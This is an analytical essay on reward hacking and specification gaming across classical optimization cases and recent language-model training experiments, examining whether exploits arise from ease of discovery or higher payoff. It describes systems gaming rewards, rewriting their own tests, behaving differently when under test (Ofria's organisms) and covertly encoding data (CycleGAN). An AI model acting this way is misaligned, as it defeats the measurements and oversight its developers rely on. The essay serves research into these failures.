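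The best possible score was a total penalty of zero, and a program that braked every plane correctly could have come about as close to it as the exploit did. Payoff therefore doesn't explain well why the search found the exploit. Of all the classical cases, this one best fits the explanation that exploits are easier to reach. Its main weakness as evidence is that only a phrase describes when the exploit appeared, with no count of generations.

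### Networks that ignored their food

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied how neural networks can learn something new without forgetting what they already know. They evolved networks whose connections could change during an agent's life. Each agent met each object several times and received a reward or a punishment when it ate one. The researchers reassigned which objects were edible in every generation, so that each agent had to learn the answers rather than inherit them.

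Some networks scored highly with almost no connections and without using most of their senses. The researchers had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could do well by eating whatever followed poison and refusing whatever followed food.

This rule requires a network to remember a single fact and invert it. The intended skill requires the network to tell the objects apart, connect each with its consequences, store that connection, and keep it while learning about other objects. These parts are of little use separately. For example, recognizing a mushroom doesn't help a network that can't remember what happened the last time it ate one.

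The exploit also scored higher than learning. Suppose an agent meets eight kinds of object five times each. A perfect learner must guess the first time it meets each kind, so it gets about four of the 40 decisions wrong. An agent that alternates can get only the first object wrong. Evolution would therefore have favoured alternation even over perfect learning, and there is no record of which came first. The researchers removed the exploit by presenting the objects in random order.

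### Agents that avoided the game

The StarCraft agents that ran away come from early work on a benchmark described in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). The benchmark consists of small battles against the game's built-in AI, in which a separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is nearby. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents in the first experiments had no shaping rewards. The team's reward went up, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the battles and saw their agents leave the area of control.

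To win as intended, agents had to learn techniques such as focusing fire, in which a team attacks one enemy at a time without firing more shots than are needed to kill it. Focusing fire is often not enough, however. A simple script that sent the whole team against the nearest enemy won 42% of battles between two armies of three Stalkers and five Zealots each, and none in many of the harder scenarios. Without shaping rewards, the agents would have earned nothing for partly learning these techniques. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trained agents on the same benchmark, describes learning from wins and losses alone as prohibitively hard in most of the benchmark's tasks. By contrast, an agent could leave the area mainly by moving in one direction, and the rest of the exploit depended on the built-in AI's behavior.

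In this case the intended skill probably earned more reward. A win counted the same whoever fought the battle. If the same AI controls both sides and the armies are equal, each side should win about half the time. One of the better training methods of 2019, trained with shaping rewards, won between 85% and 99% of battles in the benchmark's four scenarios with equal armies. An optimizer that had found both behaviours should therefore have settled on fighting, so ease better explains why the agents left.

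The exploit appeared in the researchers' first experiments, but Foerster's account doesn't describe what the agents did early in a run. The researchers ended the exploit by changing how the simulator handled its boundary. The record does not show whether the agents would eventually have learned to fight.

The *Pokémon Red* agent, which earned a bonus for unfamiliar screens, left the starting room and went outside, as its developer wanted, but then got stuck near the animated water and flowers. Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem, because an agent rewarded for unfamiliar sights could watch random static forever.

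Once the agent was outside, the exploit required it only to stay where the animated flowers were visible. Reaching the next town required a long walk in roughly the right direction, although new screens along the way would also have earned rewards. The flowers offered an endless supply of reward, so the amount of reward may have mattered as much as ease. When the developer, Peter Whidden, raised the threshold for novelty, the flowers were as easy to watch as before but no longer earned rewards, and the agent moved on. This confirms that the agent needed the reward to stay, but it doesn't show how much ease mattered, because an exploit that earns nothing won't last however easy it is.

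In NetHack, the agents that stayed on the early levels and killed monsters used only some of the skills needed to win. Winning also requires completing the rest of the quest while managing health, hunger and equipment. Staying on the early levels to kill monsters therefore cannot need more coordination than winning.

Going deeper also earns points, so an agent good enough to win would presumably score far more than one that camped. But a weaker agent may just die sooner if it goes deeper, so camping may have been the highest-scoring behaviour it could manage. In that case, both ease and payoff would explain the camping. The order in which the behaviours emerged is not informative here, because agents win so rarely that there was practically no winning behaviour to compare with the camping.

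### CoastRunners

The exploit in the boat-racing game CoastRunners is probably the most famous in reinforcement learning. The original account, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is weaker evidence of an agent choosing the easier option than the exploit's frequent citation as an example suggests.

The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent circled in a lagoon instead of finishing, timing each lap to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more on average than human players.

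It isn't clear that circling takes less coordination than finishing the course. The agent has to reach the lagoon, hold a circle despite collisions, and time its laps to match the return of the targets. But it has to master only one stretch of water, whereas an agent racing the course keeps meeting new ones. Both behaviours earn rewards along the way, since the boat scores points as soon as it hits a target. Circling may well be easier to learn, but OpenAI doesn't report a measure of difficulty for either behaviour or describe what the agent did earlier in training.

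The evidence about payoff is much better. OpenAI states that the agent scored more than anyone can by completing the course in the normal way. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with human players, most of whom were presumably trying to win the race.

Google DeepMind explains the case by treating the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was optimal. *Potential-based* shaping rewards can't do this. The designer gives every situation a value, called its potential, and the agent's reward for a move is the potential after the move minus the potential before it. (The exact formula also discounts future rewards.) If the potential were the distance travelled along the course, a boat that went forward 100 metres would gain 100 points and lose them again on its way back. A full circle would add no points, wherever the boat started, whereas the targets in the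 lagoon give the boat more points on every lap.

Ease could still have contributed. A researcher could test this by adding a bonus that made finishing the race worth as much as circling, then seeing which the agent learned first. Another test could start with an agent that has learned to race by imitating people, which OpenAI suggests as a way to avoid the problem. If ease were the whole explanation, this agent should keep racing when it trains further on the game's score, because it has already learned the hard part. If the higher score is the explanation, it should move to the lagoon once it has sampled enough laps there. OpenAI's post reports neither experiment, so the higher score explains the circling at least as well as ease does.

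### Shields that grew back

The same test gives a clearer answer for the StarCraft agents that let their enemies' shields recover, because there is a record of one training run. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows the exploit in a scenario where three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, fight five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. The benchmark's designers say the Stalkers can win only by *kiting*, which means keeping the Zealots chasing them around the map, shooting while the Zealots are far away, and retreating when they get close.

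The agents received one point for each point of damage they caused, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, all scaled down so that a team could supposedly earn at most about 20. This maximum holds only if enemies lose each point of health or shield once. Suppose a team faces five Zealots, each with 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Before scaling, a straightforward victory earns 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning. If the team lets all five shields recharge once and shoots them down again, it earns another 250, which is more than the bonus for winning. It can repeat this for as long as the battle lasts.

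In the recorded run, the agents soon learned to win almost every battle. Later, their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The benchmark counts a battle as a defeat when time runs out, so a team that spends too long on the shields loses. The ideal exploit would be to keep damaging the shields until just before the time limit and then kill the Zealots, which needs even better timing.

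So the agents learned the intended skill first and then replaced it with the exploit, which fits an explanation based on payoff but not one based on ease. The exploit also needed more coordination from an untrained team than winning did. Stalkers that can't kite die long before their shields have recovered many times, so the agents had to learn most of the intended skill before they could benefit from the exploit. Kiting was not easy. The simple script never won this scenario, and neither did one of the learning methods that the benchmark's designers tried. Once a team had mastered kiting, however, the exploit required only a small change in behaviour.

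### What the records show about order

The table groups the 11 cases by what the exploit took advantage of: a *score* that rewarded the wrong thing, the *physics* of a simulated world (including the software that runs it), or the *tests* an experimenter used. Only three of the 11 accounts document whether the exploit or the intended behavior came first within a run. In a fourth, GenProg's deleted files, the stopping rule implies an order. The exploit clearly came first in Feldt's case, but the Pokémon agent began by exploring as intended, and the StarCraft team learned to win before it exploited the shields. Only the StarCraft account includes a training curve.

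| Case | Type | Coordination the exploit needed | Recorded order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling towers | Score | Very little: a tall body | Between experiments only: falling, then walking after the fix |
| Krcah's poles | Score | Little: a top-heavy body and one kick | None |
| GenProg's deleted files | Tests | Probably little: one program deletes the files | Implied: exploit before any full repair |
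| GenProg's sleeping programs | Tests | Very little: one instruction | None |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Physics | Very little: a huge brake force | In words: exploit almost at once |
| Ellefsen's alternating networks | Tests | Little: remember and reverse the last outcome | None |
| StarCraft teams leaving the area | Physics | Little: keep moving one way | Between experiments only: exploit in the first ones |
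| Pokémon flowers | Score | Very little once outside | In words: some exploration, then exploit |
| NetHack camping | Score | Moderate: part of the skill of winning | None |
| CoastRunners | Score | Moderate: steering and timing | None |
| StarCraft shields | Score | High: kiting, then waiting | Measured: winning, then exploit |

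## Classical cases in which the exploit came late or needed more skill

The StarCraft team that farmed its enemies' shields had already learned to win, so the exploit was neither the easiest nor the earliest behaviour. Several other well-known exploits appeared late in training or needed more skill than the intended behaviour.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an area with two ramps, several boxes and randomly placed walls. The agents could drag the boxes and ramps or lock them in place. The hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned points for moving objects.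 The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

| Strategy | Total attempts when it appeared | Wait since the previous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From early on | |
| Hiders build forts out of boxes | About 25 million | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | About 100 million | 75 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | About 110 million | 10 million |
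| Seekers surf on boxes | About 380 million | 270 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes | Later | |

The counts are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues put the locking of the ramps at 132 million attempts.

Box surfing exploited a flaw in the simulation. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when they weren't on the ground. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grab it and move itself and the box together. The seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, ride it to the fort and jump in. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last new strategy.

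Ordinary ramp use and surfing both involve dragging an object, climbing and jumping. Surfing adds a second object and a ride, so it needed more coordination than the legitimate skill, and it came much later. This contradicts the premise that exploits need less coordination than intended solutions, but it fits the premise that search finds behaviours sooner when they need less coordination.

The hiders also affected when surfing appeared. While the ramps were free, a seeker had little to gain from surfing because it could take a ramp straight to the fort. Surfing became worthwhile only after the hiders locked the ramps away, so the fairest measure of its difficulty is the 270 million attempts it took after that. This was still by far the longest wait in the table.

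An earlier exploit in the same project fits much better with the usual claim that exploits are easier to reach. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first versions of the environment had no boundaries. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. This took only one grab and movement in one direction, and it always won. The researchers stopped it by adding walls and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside the play area.

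"Earlier" here means earlier in the environment's development, because no account records when the running began within a training run. The accounts differ on how common the running was. Packt Hub, which repeats OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, says that hiders ran away with a box only "in rare cases". If so, even an easy and almost unbeatable exploit usually failed to take hold.

### A bug in Q*bert

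In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops between platforms while enemies chase them. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train networks to play it. The algorithm keeps one network, tests 798 randomly altered copies of it, and moves the network towards a weighted average of the best 50.

One of the resulting agents completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For some reason the game didn't go on to the second level, and the platforms began to blink as the agent's score climbed to nearly a million points. Lehman and colleagues say that the previous record was around 24,000 and that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

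Judging by the scores, only one of three runs found the bug, and it did not do so quickly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the networks from these runs at a point they label one hour of training and again at five hours. No network averaged more than 8,000 points at one hour, but at five hours the averages were about 263,000, 17,000 and 5,000. The agent that had learned to exploit the bug scored poorly in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in how long it had to wait at the start. Almost a million points in each of the other eight would account for its average. Three runs of a rival evolution strategy from OpenAI reached at most 12,775 points.

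This exploit needed some of the intended skill, because the agent had to finish a level before the bug could occur. The agent then had to make a particular series of jumps, which it could reproduce only about a quarter of the time. This takes more coordination than clearing the first level, though perhaps less than playing the whole game well.

Another agent in the study baited an enemy into following it off the platform by waiting until the enemy was right next to it and then jumping. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points from the kill to gain a new one. Lehman and colleagues say instead that a known bug kept the game from counting the death. Either way, the agent could repeat the trick indefinitely, but only if it timed the jump well.

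The same algorithm did much worse in other games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs produced an agent that dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and soon died because it ignored its oxygen supply. The researchers describe this behavior as a local optimum that was easy to reach and probably hard to leave. It scored poorly, so it was not an exploit. Ease of reach therefore helps predict where the algorithm got stuck in Seaquest, but not the exploit it found in Q*bert.

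### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, like those in Lenski and colleagues' experiment, cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, which would have confused his results. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

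According to Lehman and colleagues, copying speeds stayed constant at first and then began to rise. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and they had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying themselves, so the test never registered their true speed. Lehman and colleagues do not say how many generations passed before the rise.

The delay makes sense because the exploit had two parts that had to evolve in a particular order, and the first brought no advantage by itself. An organism that became faster before it could detect the test would have been deleted at once. One that evolved to stop during the test, without becoming faster, would have passed and gained nothing, but its descendants could then have become faster safely.

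Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

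Ofria wanted the organisms not to get faster, which required no new behaviour. The exploit needed more coordination, but only the exploit gave an organism an advantage over others, so in this case that advantage mattered more than how easy the behaviour was to reach.

### A hidden photograph and an accidental radio

Some exploits look sophisticated to people but may have been easy for the optimizer. The CycleGAN method trains neural networks to convert images from one style to another and back. In one application, a network turned aerial photographs into street maps, and a second network had to reconstruct each photograph from its map. A third network checked that the maps looked real. The designers hoped that the first two networks would learn what buildings and roads look like in each style.

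*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) reports that the first network instead hid the photograph inside the map. Dharna and colleagues describe an example in which the original photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed plain grey there, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction because the network had encoded them in pixel differences too faint for people to see.

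Such differences can hold a lot of information. Suppose a map has 256 × 256 pixels, and the network can raise or lower each of a pixel's three colour values by one step, or leave it alone, without anyone noticing. Each pixel then has 27 possible variants and can store about 4.8 bits. The whole map can hide about 39 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph.

A person would find this code very hard to devise, but the network didn't have to find it all at once. Training measured the error in the reconstructed photograph and adjusted millions of parameters to reduce it slightly. Any faint trace of the photograph that survived in the map made the reconstruction a little better, so each small step towards the exploit was presumably rewarded. The exploit could also achieve a lower error than the intended solution, because a map without hidden data doesn't show the dots on a roof, and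 no network could have recovered them from it.

The same may be true of a circuit that Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio*, evolved on real hardware. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave, in this case at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that normally set an oscillator's rhythm. Because this made a working oscillator hard to find, they also rewarded circuits for producing any measurable signal, even noise.

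One circuit got a nearly perfect score without oscillating steadily. Dharna and colleagues explain that it used the circuit board's tracks as an antenna and amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The radio signal was steady enough during each test, which lasted only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

Although a radio sounds at least as hard to build as an oscillator, this one may have been easier to reach because it didn't have to generate a signal itself and the reward for any measurable signal favoured amplifiers from the start. Some other circuits apparently did oscillate as intended, but according to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird and Layzell found that these too were often impossible to analyse. Nobody can therefore count the choices that a working oscillator needed and compare them with the radio's.

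### Jumpers that mostly jumped

Before Peter Krcah's creatures learned to kick and somersault on long poles, he ran an experiment with a simpler fitness measure, the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. The obvious loophole was to be tall, since a tower could score well without moving. Lehman and colleagues report that towers did evolve, but only "occasionally". Otherwise the experiment produced what Krcah wanted, creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground.

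Standing still takes fewer coordinated choices than jumping by almost any count, yet the search usually found the jump. One possible reason is that a tower had to grow quite tall before it could match a jump. If a creature's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, a jumper 15 centimetres tall raises its centre of gravity to about 14.5 centimetres. A tower needs to be 29 centimetres tall to match that, almost twice the jumper's height. Perhaps a small creature could add a little spring more easily than that much height. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the account doesn't give the number of runs.

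### Exploits that increased with capability

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports that stronger agents were often more likely than weaker ones to exploit a faulty reward, and less likely to do the task properly. We would expect the opposite if exploits were generally easier than intended solutions.

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments. They trained each agent on a faulty reward, then scored it on a "true" reward representing what a designer would want. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors from 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. For five of the nine faulty rewards, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call these abrupt changes *phase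 transitions*.

| Environment | Faulty rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled a car joining a highway from a ramp. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while large networks learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp. If 20 cars travel at 25 metres per second while one stands still, the average speed of all 21 is 23.8 metres per second. If the stopped car merges and all 21 then travel at 22, the average falls to 22, even though every car is moving.

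This result is hard to explain on any view. Stopping a car seems simpler than merging, so if exploits are usually easier to reach, the small networks should have found this one first. The exploit doesn't seem to require special skill either. Perhaps a car that hesitated on the ramp disrupted traffic more than one that merged smoothly, so the reward fell before it rose. That would make the exploit hard to reach, but it wouldn't explain why larger networks reached it.

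The pandemic task is a better example of a skilful exploit. The agent could tighten, relax or maintain social distancing rules, and the faulty reward included public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, before hospitals showed much sign of infection, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low. This policy scored better on the faulty reward, but it took skill because the agent had to act on a threat that was not yet visible. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because restrictions without visible cause could provoke unrest, though someone who cared less about political cost might call it a success.

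In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the patient's expected cost, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, and the change with network size was gradual.

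In Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river. One faulty reward function encouraged the agent to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so both rewards rose together. Some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level while the game ran on, so they stayed alive without having to shoot. This looks like a classical exploit that was easy to reach, but Pan and colleagues don't report which networks found it or when.

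The researchers also varied measures of capability other than network size. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the faulty reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More infection testing in the pandemic task, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but weaker effect. In a Riverraid task that rewarded smooth flying too little, longer training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. Of these results, only the Riverraid one concerns the order in which behaviour changed during training.

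The experiments don't show how common this pattern is, since Pan and colleagues designed the faulty rewards themselves. They do suggest that payoff matters more as agents become more capable. If an exploit earns more than the intended behaviour, a better optimizer is more likely to end up with it, whether it was easy or hard to find. The faulty rewards were not obviously bad, since in most cases they correlated strongly with the true reward, even for the fully trained agents.

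An abrupt change also gives little warning. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, in at least one task.

### Is ease relative to what an agent already knows?

A defender of the usual claim can reply that ease depends on the agent's existing skills, as it did for the language models that wrote their own run_tests(). Likewise, box surfing might be hard for a new agent but easy for one that already knows how to use boxes and ramps.

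For example, suppose an agent chooses at random among four actions at each step. The intended skill takes nine right choices, with a reward after the first six. The exploit takes the same six choices, followed by two different ones.

| Behaviour | Average attempts from scratch | Average attempts once the agent has the first part |
|---|---|---|
| First part of the skill | 4,096 | |
| First part, then the exploit | 65,536 | 16 |
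| First part, then the rest of the skill | 262,144 | 64 |

The agent will almost certainly learn the first part of the intended solution before it finds the exploit. It then has about an 80% chance of finding the exploit before it learns the rest. The exploit is therefore harder than the first part of the intended solution but easier than the whole.

In Q*bert, the agent had to clear the first level before it could exploit the bug. From there, finding the bug was plausibly easier than learning to clear the later levels. But only one run in three found it, so it can't have been very easy to find, even for agents that could clear a level.

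Box surfing is a harder test. By about 100 million attempts, the seekers could use ramps, and the hiders had long been moving boxes. Since all the agents shared one network, the seekers presumably had some access to that skill too. If prior skill had made surfing easy, it should have followed soon after the hiders locked the ramps. Instead it took another 270 million attempts, 3.6 times as long as the seekers had needed to learn to use ramps. Surfing may still have been easier than any legitimate way past the locked ramps, but nobody has identified such a way to compare it with.

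Baker and colleagues also tested whether skills carry over by training copies of the agents from each phase on new tasks, such as placing boxes on marked sites. Agents from the later phases, which had built thousands of forts, were no better at these construction tasks than agents from the first phase, which had never used a tool. The researchers suspect that the network stored its skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse.

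To account for Pan and colleagues' results, a defender has to extend the reply and say that exploits are easy relative to an agent's capacity as well as its knowledge. Their large and small networks both started without any skills, so the difference lay in what they could learn.

The reply therefore changes the claim more than it defends it. The original claim implies that exploits appear early, before the intended skill, and that an agent which has learned the skill is no longer at risk of finding them. Under the revised claim, each new skill can bring new exploits within reach, so they may appear at any time. The same reasoning applies to legitimate skills, since an agent that can run will find it easier to learn to jump. The revised claim is thus that search tends to find whatever is close to current behaviour, which no longer implies that exploits are closer than intended solutions.

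The revised claim can also become circular, because a defender can explain any late exploit by saying that the agent had just acquired the necessary skills. To test this explanation, researchers would have to save copies of the agent during training and measure how often each copy produces the exploit. In hide-and-seek, they could count how often seekers climb onto a box and grab it at the start and after 110 million attempts. A large increase before surfing had earned any reward would support the explanation. If the rate didn't increase, the earlier skills probably didn't help.

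### What anecdotes can show about order

Box surfing is well documented, and that one case is enough to show that exploits don't always come first. Anecdotes are much less useful for estimating how often exploits come first, because collections such as Lehman and colleagues' select for surprising results. Krcah's ordinary jumpers appear there only as background to the stranger creatures that came later.

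Some exploits are never published. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually fix the bug, change the experiment and report only the final version. An exploit that appears in the first hour of a project may take an afternoon to fix and go unrecorded, while one that appears after weeks of normal training may become the most memorable part of the paper. On the other hand, researchers often stop training once an agent succeeds, so they never see some of the exploits that would have come later.

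Suppose researchers carry out 1,000 training runs, each with an exploit available. In 850, the agent learns the intended skill and never finds the exploit. In 100, it finds the exploit first, and in 50, it learns the skill first and finds the exploit later. Researchers tell stories about 20% of the early exploits. The table shows the resulting collection of stories if they also tell stories about 10% of the late exploits, because they miss most of them, or 60%, because late exploits are so surprising.

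| What happened | Runs | Stories if researchers miss most late exploits | Stories if late exploits are especially surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill only | 850 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit first | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Skill first, exploit later | 50 | 5 | 30 |

The exploit comes first in 80% of the stories in one collection and 40% in the other. The true figure is 10% of all runs, or two-thirds of the runs that contained an exploit. A reader couldn't detect the error from either collection alone, and adding more stories from the same researchers wouldn't correct it.

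OpenAI wrote after the hide-and-seek project that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment. This claim about frequency comes from people who saw many runs, but they gave no count. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their results surprise them. A survey would help estimate the number of surprises, but researchers' memories would probably be unreliable about the order of events within a run.

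Game testing could provide better evidence, because testers are looking for bugs and can count the runs that fail to find any. Feldt proposed using evolution to look for faults in software after his programs found one of the classical exploits, overflowing the simulated aircraft brake. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed how learning agents can supplement developers' scripts for testing video games.

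To find bugs that are hard to reach, a tester has to encourage agents to explore as well as train them to win. Training them to win would be enough if exploits were usually the easiest way to score. A robot arm experiment, also in Lehman and colleagues' collection, suggests that encouraging exploration can work. The researchers used an algorithm that looks for many different behaviours instead of a single best one, and the goal was to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They had disabled the gripper, so they expected the arm only to push the box. The search found ways to strike the box at an angle that forced the gripper open and wedged the box inside, so the arm could carry it around.

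Exploration didn't help as much in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues trained some agents only to reach unfamiliar situations. The agents moved the boxes a lot when the reward counted only box positions, but far less when it counted everything they could observe, because there were so many other ways to reach something unfamiliar. A tester using this method to look for box surfing would have needed to suspect already that the exploit involved boxes.

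## Training experiments with planted exploits

Researchers who plant an exploit can vary how hard it is and record its *onset*, the training step at which a set share of attempts, often half, use it. Since 2025, researchers have run many such experiments on language models, mostly small ones that take little compute to train repeatedly.

### Hiding the answer behind arithmetic

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) varied the difficulty of an exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct final answers. The prompt also contained the answer. In one version, the model only had to copy it. In three others, the prompt replaced the answer with an expression, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, that took one, two or three steps of arithmetic to evaluate.

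When the hint gave the plain answer, the model earned close to full reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of arithmetic delayed this, but all four versions ended near full reward. Since the problems were hard, the model presumably could not have scored so well without the hint.

The delays support the premise that search finds a behaviour sooner when the behaviour needs less coordination. But the arithmetic alone probably can't explain them. If the model got each step right 90% of the time, it would get three steps right 73% of the time, so using the hint would still earn reward in most attempts. Perhaps the starting model seldom recognized an expression as the answer, and so used the harder hints less often even before training. Researchers could check this by giving the starting model wrong hints in all four forms and counting how often its answers match them.

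Wang and colleagues see the result as support for the broader hypothesis that a model will hack when the exploit is easier to explore than the task. But even three steps of arithmetic are far easier than a hard mathematics problem, so the exploit was the easier option in all four versions. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the exploit is harder than the task.

The same paper proposes a measure of the effort behind an answer. The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning at several points, make it answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of these rewards, so a high score means little effort. Suppose they cut the reasoning at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. A model that copies the answer gets full reward at every point and scores 1, while a model that needs its reasoning might get 0, 0, 0.2,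 0.6 and 1, for a score of about 0.33.

The score rose sharply when a model learned to copy the answer and stayed low in a model trained without the hint. Reasoning length changed similarly in both models, so it would have been a poor measure of effort. But the score measures how little work an exploit takes once the model has learned it, not how easily training finds it. The two can differ greatly, since the maze's 12-digit code takes a few seconds to type but years to find.

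### Starting frequency and onset

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes much simpler exploits. The company, which offers tools for training AI models, asked Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to write stories about an ancient forest. The company secretly rewarded the model for using one particular word, and repeated the experiment with different words. Each run lasted 100 steps.

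The last column of the table shows how long each word would have taken if its spread had followed the replicator equation, where the time to reach half grows with the logarithm of the word's rarity. The prediction is scaled to match "forgotten".

| Word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it | Logarithmic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 |
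| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 29 |

The predicted number of steps is right for "midnight" but much too low for the three rarest words. "Tuesday" was predicted to appear in half of the stories by step 29, but after 100 steps it appeared in only 47.7%.

Prime Intellect summarizes the numbers differently, saying that each doubling above a baseline of about 1% saves three to five steps and that the relationship flattens below 1%. The first claim roughly fits, though it rests on only three words. The second is wrong for most of the range, because the relationship gets steeper except between "ocean" and "copper". Each halving of the baseline adds about three steps between "forgotten" and "midnight" and about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean", and the single halving from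 "copper" to "Tuesday" adds more than 55.

The baselines of the rare words are also very uncertain. All six percentages match whole-number counts out of 640 stories (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535). If those were the counts, "Tuesday" appeared only once, and its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

Most of the 100 steps must have gone into amplification rather than discovery. Each training step used a batch of 128 stories, so a word with a frequency of 0.16% would appear about once every five steps. Logarithmic growth would make rarity a minor obstacle once search has found a behaviour, but rarity seems to have been a major obstacle here.

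The judge experiments of Lyu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Across the 12 runs in which an exploit took hold, halving the rate at which it initially earned reward (its baseline frequency times the judge's acceptance rate) roughly doubled the number of steps to onset. If the number of steps grew only logarithmically as the rate fell, each halving would have added a fixed number of steps instead. They suggest that an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded attempts before it takes hold. For example, an exploit that needs 400 rewarded attempts would take 100 steps at four per step and 200 steps at two per step. The actual number of rewarded attempts before onset ranged from 234 to 804.

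This relationship partly reflects how they defined onset, which was the point when an exploit's share of attempts had risen by five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This definition includes the slow early phase and leaves out most of the later growth, which is closer to logarithmic.

Lyu and colleagues also predicted the results of six further runs in which they planted only two exploits, one that the model produced more often and another that the judge accepted more often. Before training, they recorded which exploit should take hold first and in what range of steps, and they were right about both in all six runs. This is some of the best evidence that researchers can measure beforehand how easy an exploit is to reach, although they had raised the baseline frequencies themselves and tested only one small model.

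Baseline frequency is a weaker guide to when exploitation begins if other parts of the training also change. Deng and colleagues did 325 training runs with two sizes of Qwen3, most in the environment where a model could write its own run_tests(). With the same starting model, sampling more attempts per problem made exploitation begin at an earlier training step. The researchers attribute this to a better chance of finding a rare exploit in each batch. But each step then uses more attempts, so an earlier step doesn't necessarily mean fewer attempts in total.

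Chance also affects onset. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the typical onset of five others with identical settings, the estimate was off by about 24% on average. Their simulator, SimHack, had an error of 11%. It tracks only how often the model solves each problem, cheats on it or does something else, and how the results on one problem affect the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onset in the larger one. Onset is fairly predictable, but predicting it requires accounting for the whole training procedure as well as the starting frequency.

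These findings are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits competing within the same run. Differences in batch size or problem order affect all of those exploits at once, so they matter less for which one the model learns first.

### Honest tasks that are too easy or too hard

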